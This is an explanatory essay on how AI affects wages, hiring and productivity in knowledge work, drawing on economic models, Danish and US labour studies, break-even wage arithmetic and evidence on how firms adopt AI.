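Suppose a product sells for $100 and takes one hour of work at $60 and $40 of capital, including interest. A new method needs half an hour of work and $50 of capital, so it costs $80. Firms adopt it, and the extra profit leads them to expand and compete for workers. If the cost of capital does not change, competition raises the wage until the new method also costs $100, so half an hour of work costs $50. The wage rises from $60 to $100 an hour, while labour's share of the price falls from 60 to 50 per cent. For the wage to drop below $60, the cost of the new method's capital would have to rise from $50 to more than $70.

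Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, extend the reasoning to many goods and many types of worker. Firms adopt a new method only if it is cheaper at existing wages. Competition then brings costs back up to the selling price. If capital costs no more than before, this can happen only if at least one group of workers is paid more. Average wages rise if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been doing. In an earlier version, Caselli and Manning add the condition that the technology must not weaken competition, and note that some groups of workers may still lose.

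Simon had considered the comparison between workers and horses that Patel put to Nadella. He answered that people stopped breeding horses when demand for them fell, whereas the number of human workers does not shrink in the same way. This is only partly reassuring, because horses as a group lost even though the economy gained, and under Caselli and Manning's result the same could happen to any one type of worker.

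The argument fails if capital becomes scarce. Ben Moll, an economist who has worked on the question with Restrepo, commented on the Digitopoly post that their work overturns the result by assuming that savers supply more capital only at a higher return. The slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* point out that workers would then be suffering from too little investment, not too much. In Yango's model, AI raises returns on all capital, and most of all on AI itself. In the United States, the return on capital outside finance has been above its historical norm since the pandemic, so the assumption that capital costs stay unchanged may not hold today, though higher profits from market power would look much the same in the data.

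Even if average pay rises, which knowledge workers gain may depend on how capable the AI is and whether it can work on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable staff do routine work and pass hard problems to experts. In the model, if AI agents work on their own at the level of junior staff, the least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with the agents and the best experts switch to supervising AI. If the agents match the experts, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower than with agents that work on their own.

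The effect of automation on pay also depends on which firms automate. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* argues that the least productive firms in an industry set a floor under its wages. When they adopt better technology, the floor rises and other firms have to pay more to keep their staff. When only the leading firms automate, they pull further ahead and keep more of their income as profit.

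### When AI can do all the work that growth needs

Cheap capital protects pay in these models because production still needs people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens if production no longer needs them. It assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He separates work that growth requires, such as producing energy and advancing science, from work that people value but that growth does not need, such as hospitality, literature or perhaps academic economics. In the long run computers do all of the essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may always do some of the other work, because automating it is never worth the computing power.

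Wages then cannot rise above the cost of the computing needed to do the same job. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $15 of computing, no firm will pay an accountant more than $15 an hour. Wages do not fall to zero, because a person who does the job frees computing power for other valuable uses. But output keeps growing with computing power while wages stay capped, so labour's share of income heads towards zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that in every standard model of automation and growth, the labour share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) recounts that Patel and the economist Philip Trammell have argued for the same outcome.

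Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up no lower than before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If the market paid them less than that, moving them to the zone would raise total output, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much. The argument depends on competitive markets, and it weakens if the zone also needs land or energy that the AI economy will pay more for.

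The limit may be far away. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, eight billion human brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. However, AI does not have to match a brain's computing capacity to draft a contract, so wages in some occupations could reach their ceiling much sooner.

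The path there depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least of it, and total wages rise as they do. If know-how is scarce, firms adopt each new system as soon as it works, and a group of workers whose last remaining task goes to AI takes a sudden pay cut. Restrepo has sat on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

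### The wage at which automation stops paying

In the price channel, a firm compares wages with computing costs for each task and automates the task when AI plus human checking costs less than having a person do all of it.

Take a task that occupies a person for 40 minutes at $60 an hour, and so costs $40. An AI system does it with $4 of computing, after which the person spends 10 minutes checking the result, which costs $10. The total is $14, so the firm saves $26 each time. If the wage falls, the person gets cheaper, but so does the checking. The two methods cost the same when

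break-even wage = computing cost ÷ (hours to do the task − hours to check it)

Here the break-even wage is $4 ÷ 0.5, or $8 an hour. Pay would have to fall by 87 per cent before the firm had no reason to automate. If the computing cost $25 instead, the break-even wage would be $50, and a 17 per cent pay cut would be enough.

| Hourly wage | Person does the task | AI with $4 of computing | AI with $25 of computing |
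|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40.00 | $14.00 | $35.00 |
| $50 | $33.33 | $12.33 | $33.33 |
| $30 | $20.00 | $9.00 | $30.00 |
| $8 | $5.33 | $5.33 | $26.33 |

Errors raise the break-even wage. If one draft in four is useless and the person has to do the task from scratch, that adds 10 minutes on average, so AI saves 20 minutes instead of 30. The break-even wage rises to $12 with $4 of computing. With $25 of computing it rises to $75, so the firm would not automate at today's wage of $60. If checking takes as long as doing the task, AI saves no money at any wage.

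The checker's wage matters too. If only a senior colleague on $120 an hour can approve the work, 10 minutes of checking costs $20, and this doesn't change when junior pay falls. The AI route then costs $24 even with cheap computing, and a junior on $36 an hour would cost the same. Lower junior pay therefore slows automation more in work where a highly paid person has to take responsibility for the result, as in law or medicine.

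### Computing costs against wages

The computing cost of a given amount of AI work has been falling much faster than wages plausibly could. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent. Spending therefore rose about 2.4-fold a year and output about 21-fold, which implies that the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly 90 per cent a year. At that rate, the $25 of computing in the example would cost about $3 a year later, and the break-even wage would drop from $50 to about $6. If the price halved every three months, as Nadella's figure has it, the break-even wage would drop to about $3.

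The same numbers show how AI bills can become a burden while prices collapse. As prices fell, firms used so much more AI, on more and harder tasks, that their total spending on it more than doubled each year. If a company's staff use AI heavily but neither finish more work nor need fewer hours, the company pays for computing on top of wages. Price would then limit automation through the budget, with managers rationing AI even though each task looks cheap.

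A large AI bill can still save a firm money when the AI does replace hours of work. Suppose a software firm spends $120,000 on AI to rewrite an old program, and this saves its programmers 6,000 hours, a little over three people's work for a year. The break-even wage is then $20 an hour, a third of the $60 in the earlier example. But rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the result is easier to check than most office work.

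Lower wages would therefore slow automation only if they fell faster than computing costs. There is little sign of this in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's US data, where AI has affected employment much more than base pay. If firms hire fewer people but pay the remaining staff as before, the break-even comparison does not change and so does not discourage further automation.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to invent new tasks for people. This feedback stabilises the economy only if capital stays expensive enough relative to wages. If capital becomes cheap enough in the long run, firms automate every task. The recent fall in computing costs pushes towards that outcome, at least for tasks that AI can do reliably.

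Lower wages therefore do little to slow the automation of most knowledge work that AI already does well, and their effect is likely to weaken. It should last longest where a task uses a great deal of computing, needs long or expensive checking, or pays little to begin with. In Restrepo's limit case, the effect is permanent for some work, because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify the computing. Even where low wages protect people's jobs in this way, they don't give those people a share of the gains.

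## Who has gained from AI in knowledge work so far?

When AI lets an office get more done in an hour, the gain can go to workers as higher pay or time back, to the employer as profit, or to customers as lower prices. The companies that supply the AI take part of it in what they charge. Researchers have measured workers' pay and time far better than the other three. The best measurements come from Denmark, where the state keeps monthly records of people's earnings and hours.

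### Pay and time in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including accountants, lawyers, software developers, journalists, customer support staff and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and 115,000 in late 2024, and about 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers each time. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

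Danish users said chatbots saved them 2.8 per cent of their working hours on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The figure ranged from 0.6 per cent for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8 per cent for marketing staff whose employers did. Experiments on particular tasks had found gains of 15 per cent or more, but the typical Danish user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day.

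About 80 per cent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks or more leisure. Chatbots also created new or additional work for about 17 per cent of users and for 5 per cent of people who did not use them, such as teachers who now have to work out whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote an essay.

Even less of the gain reached workers' pay. In the survey, 97 per cent of workers said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Using the answers of the few who reported an effect and the time each person saved, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that 3 per cent of the time savings passed through to earnings where employers did not encourage chatbots, and 7 per cent where they did. Official records also show little effect. Users already earned about 7 per cent more than comparable non-users before ChatGPT existed, and from November 2022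 to June 2024 the two groups' pay moved together closely enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent.

Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83 per cent of workers had used one, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere, and 21 per cent used one daily, compared with 8 per cent. The benefits that users reported, such as time saved and better work, were 10 to 40 per cent greater, but there was no large difference in recorded pay. Employers chose whether to encourage chatbots, so some of these differences may come from other things they do well. However, the age, size, productivity and ownership of firms explain hardly any of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots.

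*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updates the study with pay records to December 2024. It still finds no effect, but its margin of error is wider and rules out only changes of more than 2 per cent. Daily users did no better than others, nor did people who saved more than an hour a day or people whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training.

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs to earn more, with or without AI, so chatbots cannot be the cause of all 12 points. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute 3 of the points to moves into better-paid occupations, but too few people switched to raise average earnings.

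Suppose a Danish user earns the equivalent of $60 an hour. The time saved each week is then worth about $62. On the survey estimate, between $2 and $4 of this goes to the worker as higher pay. If the chatbot costs the employer $30 a month, its supplier gets about $7 a week. The employer gains the rest, a little over $50, if the worker spends the saved hour on something that brings in money, and customers gain it if the firm cuts its prices. Nobody gains it if the worker spends the hour on unnecessary work, such as reading reports that aren't needed.

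### How firms shared gains before AI

A pass-through of 3 to 7 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much workers usually get when their employer does well. Rent sharing means that a firm pays its staff part of its extra profit, on top of what they could earn elsewhere, and patents offer a good way to measure it. *Who Profits from Patents* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) linked US patent applications to the tax records of firms and their workers. It compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with those whose applications it initially rejected, so that the two groups differed mainly in the ruling.

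Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar that a patent brought in, and those employed at the firm since the year of the application received roughly twice that share. Most of the money went to men and to the better-paid half of the staff, who also became more likely to stay. Starting pay for new recruits did not change. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms share their gains with senior workers because they cost the most to replace.

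The gap between 30 cents and a few cents is less certain than it looks, because the low Danish figure comes from workers' own reports. If the saved hour was worth its cost in wages, a 30-cent share would have raised the average user's pay by about 0.8 per cent, which is too small a rise for the updated pay records to rule out. People who saved more than an hour a day provide a better test, since a 30-cent share would have raised their pay by about 4 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of a rise for them either, although estimates for smaller groups are less precise.

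Firms may also share less profit with workers from a chatbot than from a patent. A patent creates extra profit to share because rivals cannot copy the invention, whereas any firm can subscribe to a chatbot. The advantage shrinks as competitors do the same, and in a competitive industry the gain should eventually go to customers. Workers will not earn much extra for skill with a chatbot either if most colleagues can learn it in a few weeks.

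Chatbots could also weaken the position of the senior staff who gained most from patents. In experiments, AI helps the least experienced people most, which should make experience easier to replace, but firms' hiring suggests the opposite.

### Young people who do not get hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept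 pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them or cutting base pay, so wage figures leave out the people who lost most.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand a task over or work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. Where they mostly used AI as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is some of the best evidence that AI is the cause, because one would not expect higher interest rates or the spread of remote work to produce this pattern.

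But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving apart during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 per cent relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 per cent once the researchers adjusted for the proportion of graduates in each occupation. This may mean that the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do.

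The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a post for the Banque de France, finds that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs. However, fewer contracts also ended, and the total headcount of firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that of other firms.

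The American and French researchers infer AI's effect from the kinds of jobs that shrank, whereas Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, observe which firms bought an AI system and when. They study GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38 per cent of US programmers. At large firms, lawyers, security staff and buyers must approve such software before anyone can install it. These people already meet at regular reviews of the firm's contract with GitHub, which hosts its code, and the firms had set their review schedules before Copilot existed. Firms with earlier reviews were therefore more likely to buy Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

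A year after a review, firms were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical staff a month than firms still waiting for theirs. The review had led only about one firm in five to buy Copilot, so the effect on those firms was several times larger. Their technical hiring fell by 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with 1.3 more years of experience on average than before. As in the payroll data, firms did not dismiss more people.

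Two checks support the result. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants, whom Copilot does not help. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub.

### Why the job studies disagree

Danish data seem to contradict this. Young people's employment has also fallen there in several of the exposed occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The proportion of early-career workers in those occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers' encouragement of chatbots can explain at most 0.14 points of that fall, or about a quarter.

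Differences in method explain part of the conflict. Researchers who compare occupations also pick up the effects of other changes after 2022, which were large for technology jobs. At firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a general slump of this kind accounts for at least half of the decline in technical hiring. If so, studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI attribute too much to AI.

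Researchers who compare firms that use AI with firms that do not may overlook job losses caused by AI. The firms that bought Copilot early had been hiring more people before it came out, so their growth could hide a later cut in jobs. In a euro-area survey reported by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service firms that use AI more heavily expect faster employment growth. AI could be the cause, or expanding firms could be the ones that buy AI. The Danish researchers check for this by comparing trends before ChatGPT, but the check cannot detect differences that arose later.

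Firms might also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. Hiring would then fall at both users and non-users, and comparing them would show no difference even though AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this as a possible explanation, along with wider economic conditions.

The Danish records also stop in 2024 and cover chatbots in general, whereas the Copilot data run to June 2025 and cover a tool built into programmers' daily work. Raymond and Dillon's design is the most convincing of the four. It supports the conclusion that AI has cut junior hiring in programming at large firms, which had about 8,000 employees on average. It does not show whether the people those firms turned away found similar jobs elsewhere, or how far the result applies to accountancy or law. Even among programmers, the quarterly cut amounts to less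 than 0.2 per cent of these firms' total workforce, and it had not changed the number of technical staff after a year.

### Employers and their customers

Even if workers got a few dollars of the $62 and little free time, the direct evidence that their employers kept the rest is poor. Company accounts in the Danish registers ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether profits had risen. Most of the chief executives whom PwC surveyed had seen no benefit from AI.

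Findings from French firms are similar. Genre and Parpais (2026) use a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from February to April 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31 per cent of the users had seen any productivity gains. Over the next three years the firms expected larger gains, moderately fewer staff and no significant fall in their selling prices.

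If all three expectations came true and pay did not rise, the gains would go to the firms and their AI suppliers. But a firm that expects to keep its prices up may be overlooking its competitors, who will have the same software. Customers also gain, though less visibly, when prices stay flat while other prices rise.

Some customers have gained more directly by doing the work themselves with a chatbot. Demand for freelance writing, translation and similar services on online platforms fell by 20 to 50 per cent after ChatGPT's release, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite. A small business that used to pay a translator for its brochures can now produce a passable translation itself for almost nothing. It saves money that the translator used to earn, and surveys of translators' prices will not capture that saving.

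### The suppliers of AI

The money a firm pays for AI goes to several companies. A model developer such as OpenAI sells the subscription and pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys its chips from a chip maker. Some companies do more than one of these things. Google, for example, develops models, rents out computing and designs some of its own chips.

The model developer may lose money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and probably more, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs. OpenAI's investors are in effect paying for part of what its customers receive. The size of that part is unclear, because some of the money goes to developing future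 models rather than serving today's users.

The money OpenAI loses becomes income for others, including its staff, cloud companies and, through them, chip makers. Chip makers have the safest position because they are paid when they sell the chips. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, made a net profit of $72.9 billion on sales of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, a margin of about 56%. Cloud companies pay for chips and buildings years before they earn the money back. They profit only if customers keep renting the computing until the chips go out of date, and some of their largest customers are loss-making model developers.

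These profits reflect how much firms and investors are willing to invest in AI, not how much more productive knowledge work has become. A chip maker earns the same from a sale whether the AI that runs on the chips saves an accountant an hour a day or none at all. Firms that only use AI have to recover what they spend on it through savings or extra sales, and many have not done so yet.

### Highly paid workers as owners

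Workers who own shares can gain from AI through their savings even if it holds down their pay. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, examines this using a British survey of 28,588 workers' incomes and wealth between 2016 and 2020. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. The best-paid tenth also had the most wealth, held the largest proportion of it in assets such as company shares, and depended least on wages.

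The paper then models what would happen if AI took over tasks on the scale of earlier automation. Wages fall for high earners, whose tasks AI displaces, and rise for low earners, who benefit from a more productive economy. Returns on capital go up because capital becomes scarce. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everybody has the same to 100 when one person has everything.

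| Change in the Gini coefficient in the model | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.7 points | +7.2 points |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.1 points | +6.9 points |

AI and earlier automation widen the gap in wealth by similar amounts, but only AI narrows the gap in wages. That narrowing depends on AI replacing the work of high earners. If AI mostly makes them better at their jobs, their pay falls less, low-paid workers gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not shrink. When Rockall and colleagues let firms in their model choose how much AI to use, firms automate more, because replacing expensive work saves more money, and the gap in wealth widens further.

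A simple example shows why the same pay cut can hurt one worker far more than another. Suppose AI lowers pay by 5 per cent for both a lawyer and an office clerk:

| | Lawyer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Shares owned | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay lost each year | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| Extra annual return on shares needed to make up for it | 1.5 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

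A moderately good run in the stock market could leave the lawyer better off overall, but almost certainly not the clerk. Share ownership is also very unequal in the United States, where the wealthiest tenth of households hold close to nine tenths of company shares, according to the Federal Reserve.

The IMF paper covers only people who have jobs, so it leaves out the young people whom firms are not hiring. A 23-year-old who cannot find a first job as a programmer has no salary and has had no chance to save and buy shares, so gains almost nothing as an owner.

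## How do firms bring AI into knowledge work?

Far more firms have bought AI than have changed how they work because of it. Changing the work is harder than buying a licence because it takes months of effort and costs money before it earns any. A firm that has only bought a licence has few gains to share.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from about a quarter to more than two thirds, depending on which firms researchers ask and how they word the question. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous fortnight to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent had by late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function in November 2025, the figure jumped to 17.3 per cent, and it had risen to 24.6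 per cent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The next figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones. Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", because an executive order changed the term the government uses.

Other researchers find much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI, based on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI. That figure is based on payments by customers of Ramp, a spending-management company,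 and firms that buy such software probably buy other new software too.

Part of the gap comes from counting every firm equally, whatever its size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 per cent of the workforce. Only about one in ten businesses answered the Census Bureau's survey, so the true figures could be noticeably higher or lower.

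*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to the largest American listed companies. The study used a language model to score each company on what its annual report said about AI, from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). Annual reports are a useful source because the law forbids companies to mislead investors in them, though a company may use AI without mentioning it. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5. Two thirds of those were technology companies, and only about 4 per cent of companies outside technology scored 5.

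| Measure | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more staff (Willison's average of six surveys) | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US businesses that pay for AI (St. Louis Fed) | September 2026 | more than half |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | winter 2025–26 | 69% |
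| S&P 500 firms with AI in production or deeper (Yu and colleagues) | 2025 | 21% |
| S&P 500 firms with AI at the core of the business (Yu and colleagues) | 2025 | 11% |

Firms that have adopted AI also make limited use of it. In the Census data, 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

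But firms that already use AI are quickly using more of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. The amount of text the product generated for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold for firms that were already customers in June 2025. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the growth. Office staff of every kind used it, mostly for writing and technical work, and early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm.

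Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors. They are careful about what they conclude from their data, because the records measure text, and a firm can produce four times as much text without finishing any more work.

### Buying licences and changing the work

Nadella's example of changed work is the sales forecast. Before PCs and email, he told Patel, a multinational company made a forecast by sending faxes round its offices. Somebody gathered the numbers into a memo, which went round again, and the forecast was ready just in time for the next quarter at best. Then somebody put a spreadsheet in an email and let everyone edit it. Most of the gain came from no longer having to pass paper round, rather than from the spreadsheet's faster arithmetic.

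One experiment shows how little changes when firms give staff an AI tool without reorganising their work. It gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen staff among 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but their meetings and mix of tasks stayed much the same, since one person cannot cancel a meeting or remove an approval step that involves other people.

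Bonney and colleagues find that firms that use AI in more functions, and spend more on changing their operations, are more likely to have cut staff because of AI. After controlling for this, they find no significant link between job cuts and how widely individual workers use AI for their tasks. Broader use is also associated with better business performance. The kind of adoption that most improves performance therefore also seems to threaten jobs most, although successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

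Firms still rarely attribute job cuts to AI. Tabarrok reports that when the Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had fallen, 2.3 per cent said it had risen and 95.7 per cent said it had not changed. These answers are compatible with the fall in junior hiring at firms that bought GitHub Copilot, because a firm with 8,000 employees could hire a dozen fewer programmers in a quarter and reasonably answer "no change".

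### Where the saved time goes

Most Danish chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Similarly, American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) report gains that come mainly from new products and more demand, and less from cutting costs. Measured gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive.

In a survey for Glean's *Work AI Index*, workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours supplying it with context, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. If the 11 hours do not already allow for this, the net saving is about 4.6 hours. Only 13 per cent thought their organisation was doing significantly better as a result. Glean sells software that supplies AI with company information, so it gains if customers believe that missing context is the problem. The 11 hours is also about ten times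 the saving that Danish users reported.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees, by contrast, expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

### Why the gains come late

New technology can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the line on a graph. Their explanation is that when staff spend months redesigning a process, cleaning up data and learning new tools, the hours count as a cost, but the valuable thing they are building doesn't count as output. Productivity therefore looks worse than it is while the firm is investing, and later appears to grow faster than it does.

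Suppose an accountancy firm has 100 staff. In the first year it takes 8 of them off client work to reorganise files, test the AI and train colleagues. It needs fewer people for this in later years, and the new process makes everybody else more productive.

| Year | Staff on the redesign | Extra output per person on client work | Measured output (before = 100) | Output if the redesign counted, at cost |
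|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0% | 92 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 104 | 108 |
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 114 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 8 per cent in the first year and then grows by 24 per cent in two years, while true productivity stays the same in the first year and then grows by 15 per cent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this reasoning to computers and software in the United States, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed.

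Evidence from factories suggests that the early dip can also be real. Kristina McElheran and three co-authors (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Those that adopted AI for production lost productivity and profit in the short run, while their stocks of half-finished goods grew. The losses were worst at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from dropping established management routines, such as tracking targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived eventually grew faster.

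That proviso matters because firms for which AI was a costly mistake may have closed and left the data. A dip looks the same whether or not gains will follow, so a manager with a failing AI project can claim that the gains are still to come. Yu and colleagues find a J-curve in profit margins at large listed companies, with margins highest at the firms that use AI most deeply. But those firms have no higher revenue per employee than others, and many are technology companies that were already very profitable.

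The gains are still hard to see in the economy as a whole. US productivity growth has picked up since late 2022. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, though this explains little of the overall pickup. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI in the revised figures. If office work follows the same path as factories, the statistics may not show for several years whether AI is raising productivity.

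### Lean production as a model

Nadella called the change that offices face "Lean for knowledge work", after lean production, the system Toyota developed to remove waste and continually improve every step of a process.

A clear test of lean production took place at a General Motors car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 and reopened it two years later as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in which Toyota ran production. Most of the workers came from the old plant and belonged to the same union. By the end of 1986 they were building cars with about half the labour the old plant had needed, mostly without more advanced machinery. General Motors owned half of the venture and could send managers to see how it worked, yet took many years to spread the methods to its other plants.

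NUMMI's managers had also promised not to lay people off unless the company's survival was at stake, and they kept the promise when sales slumped in 1988. The promise may have helped make the workers cooperate, but its effect is hard to separate from the changes Toyota made to their training, teams and supervision at the same time. People who had already lost their jobs once also had a strong reason to make the new plant work.

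Patel pointed out that lean production physically changed the factory floor and exposed bottlenecks that nobody had noticed. Delays are harder to see in an office, because a half-finished contract sits in somebody's inbox while half-built cars pile up in the open. Managers who want to redesign office work therefore have to ask the people who do it where the delays are. Nadella told the Latent Space podcast in June 2026 that one hard lesson of the past two years was how much work it takes to prepare a company's information before AI can use it.

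### How managers go about it

Some companies order their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted to hire would have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Orders like this probably raise use, but nobody seems to have compared similar firms with and without them. Counts of messages or tokens are easy to inflate, since a person can ask for ten summaries and read none of them. By the summer of 2026 this practice was known as "tokenmaxxing", and Nadella told Latent Space that it arose because the industry had not tied the use of tokens to the value they create.

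There is better evidence that workers use AI more when employers explain and support its use. Christos Makridis (2025), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that workers who clearly understood their organisation's plan for AI were more likely to use it often. This was the strongest link with use that he found, but well-run firms may both explain their plans better and hire people who like new tools. In Denmark, too, use was much higher where employers encouraged it.

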